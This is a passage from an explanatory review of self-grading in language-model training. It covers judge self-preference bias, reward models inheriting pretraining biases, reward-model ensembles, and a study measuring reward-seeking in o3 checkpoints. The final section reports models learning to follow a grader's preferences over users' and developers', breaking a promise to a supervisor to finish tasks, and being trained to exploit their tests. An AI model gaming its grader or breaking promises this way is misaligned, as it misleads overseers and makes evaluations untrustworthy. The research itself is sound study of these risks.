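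A model's agreement with itself can be a useful reward on questions the model usually gets right. Chen and colleagues don't trust such agreement in general. They chose not to have the model write a solution with each question and check later answers against it, because the same weights would produce both, and the solution would be as prone to error as the answers. For programming, the model instead wrote tests, and a computer ran the code against them.

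### Whether judges favor their own answers

A generative judge might also prefer its own writing to better work by others. This bias is hard to measure, because a strong model that often picks its own answer may often have written the best one.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in answer quality from their measure of self-preference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 models on a ten-point scale, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. They measured how often each model, acting as judge, chose its own answer in these pairs, then subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that didn't include its answers. A judge that chose its own answer 60% of the time against a baseline of 50% would have a bias of 10 percentage points.

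More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. Having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. However, the pairs were only roughly equal. The two scoring models' ratings of the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, which is more than the gap allowed within a pair.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suggest that much of the measured bias toward a model's own answers arises because a model that gets a question wrong often fails to recognize the right answer too, and so sometimes chooses its own wrong answer by chance. To correct for this, they measured how likely a judge was to choose its own inferior answer and subtracted how likely it was to choose another model's inferior answer to the same question.

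About half of the results they reproduced from earlier studies were no longer statistically significant after this correction. But the remaining bias was larger in bigger models of the Qwen2.5 family. This table shows the figures for AlpacaEval, in percent:

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 48.7 | −0.4 |
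| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The largest judge made the fewest mistakes in its own favor, but it would not have made about half of them if the answer had not been its own. The smallest judge performed close to chance no matter whose answer it was judging.

It's less clear how much this bias harms self-grading during training. When a model grades eight of its own answers against one another, GRPO would cancel a fixed bonus for its own work, because all eight answers receive it. The harm would come from a bias toward the model's most typical answers, which would make its writing more uniform with each update. Neither study tested that. The bias matters more directly when the model compares its own answers with outside ones, or when a developer relies on its grades to decide whether training has worked.

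### How independent a second copy is

A judge with its own weights can still be built on the same model as the policy, and this may bias its scores. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. In nine of 12 pairings of different models built on Qwen, the judge showed a bias toward the other model's output.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied what a reward model keeps from the language model it started as. They asked ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The answers were single tokens, so they could get each reward model's score for every token in its vocabulary.

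They then compared the ranks of words from two lists that psychologists use. One list covers agency, or individual achievement, and includes "success" and "skills". The other covers communion, or relationships, and includes "love" and "friends". The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For the question about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

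Different training data can't fully explain this. In one earlier comparison, the same developer had trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same preferences. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama model to forms of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models themselves. The probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to the same words showed the same pattern, both after instruction training and after pretraining alone. The researchers also treated the difference between the two language models as an implicit reward, much as DPO does:

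score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is a token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The first factor prevents tokens that are improbable under both models from dominating. If "Freedom" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, its score is 0.3 × log 5 = 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a larger log-ratio, 6.9 instead of 1.6, but its score is almost zero. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between a Llama and a Gemma model.

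To find out whether preference training could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both in each comparison. With 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With subsets of another dataset, the gap shrank as the amount of data increased, and it took about 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of it.

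More data didn't always close the gaps between model families. Reward models built on Qwen leaned even further toward communion than Gemma's, and they still differed from the other two families after 100,000 training pairs. A Llama and a Gemma reward model from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Those two had kept their next-token layer, and their training had preserved their ability to write text. Christian and colleagues think this may have preserved the bias too, though they haven't tested it. If they are right, a reward built into a working language model would be especially hard to rid of biases from pretraining.

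Single words are a narrow test of values, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" isn't an error. Still, the experiments show that a reward model and a policy copied from the same language model can start with the same leanings, and that the usual amount of preference training may not remove them. A policy that leans toward communion words would then get its rewards from a model that shares that leaning.

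### Different pretraining and shared errors

A developer can look for more independence by combining several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by comparing two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models built on Google's T5. In one, all five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning. In the other, each came from a separate pretraining run with different random choices.

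Suppose five reward models score an ordinary answer between 0.9 and 1.1, and score a strange answer 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy trained on the first reward model alone would learn to write the strange answer. A policy trained on the lowest of the five scores would learn to write the ordinary answer, because its lowest score is 0.9 and the strange answer's is 0.1. Using the lowest score protects the policy only if the reward models make different mistakes.

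The ensembles whose members were pretrained separately resisted exploitation better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. Reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary test data could still disagree widely about a trained policy's answers.

Even separate pretraining didn't stop all exploitation, because all five reward models learned some of the same mistakes from their shared preference data. In one task, for example, policies learned to format more of their answers as lists. More pretraining runs won't remove errors that come from the shared labels.

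However, Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked badly when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models. A reward model closely related to the policy may therefore give a more usable reward but share more of the policy's errors. Pretraining a separate model also costs far more than copying one, unless the developer can use a separate model that already exists.

### Learning to please an external grader

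Even with a fully independent grader, the policy can learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they investigated whether reinforcement learning makes it more common.

If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the developer and one that follows the grader act alike, so ordinary behavior can't show which one a model follows. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, which described the grader as preferring one style of code and users as preferring another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They measured reward-seeking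 by how much more often the model used a style when the documents described it as the grader's preference rather than the users'.

The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or the developer. It identified the right target in most tests, though the model trained to please users often still favored the grader.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed much less during the run when the documents described a conflict between users and the developer, with no grader involved.

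The same thing happened when honesty was at stake. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the work only by using it. The documents described either the grader as rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, or the reverse. This table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty |
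|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty. A developer who tested only under that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

The increase was strong on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for the results. The versions they tested had not gone through the safety training that a released model gets.

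Training models to cheat made reward-seeking stronger. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 percentage points to 86. The same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Separate weights prevent the policy from changing the grader, but the policy can still learn what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues didn't test a model that supplies its own reward. Such a model might need to learn less about its grader, since the same weights already contain the grading standard.
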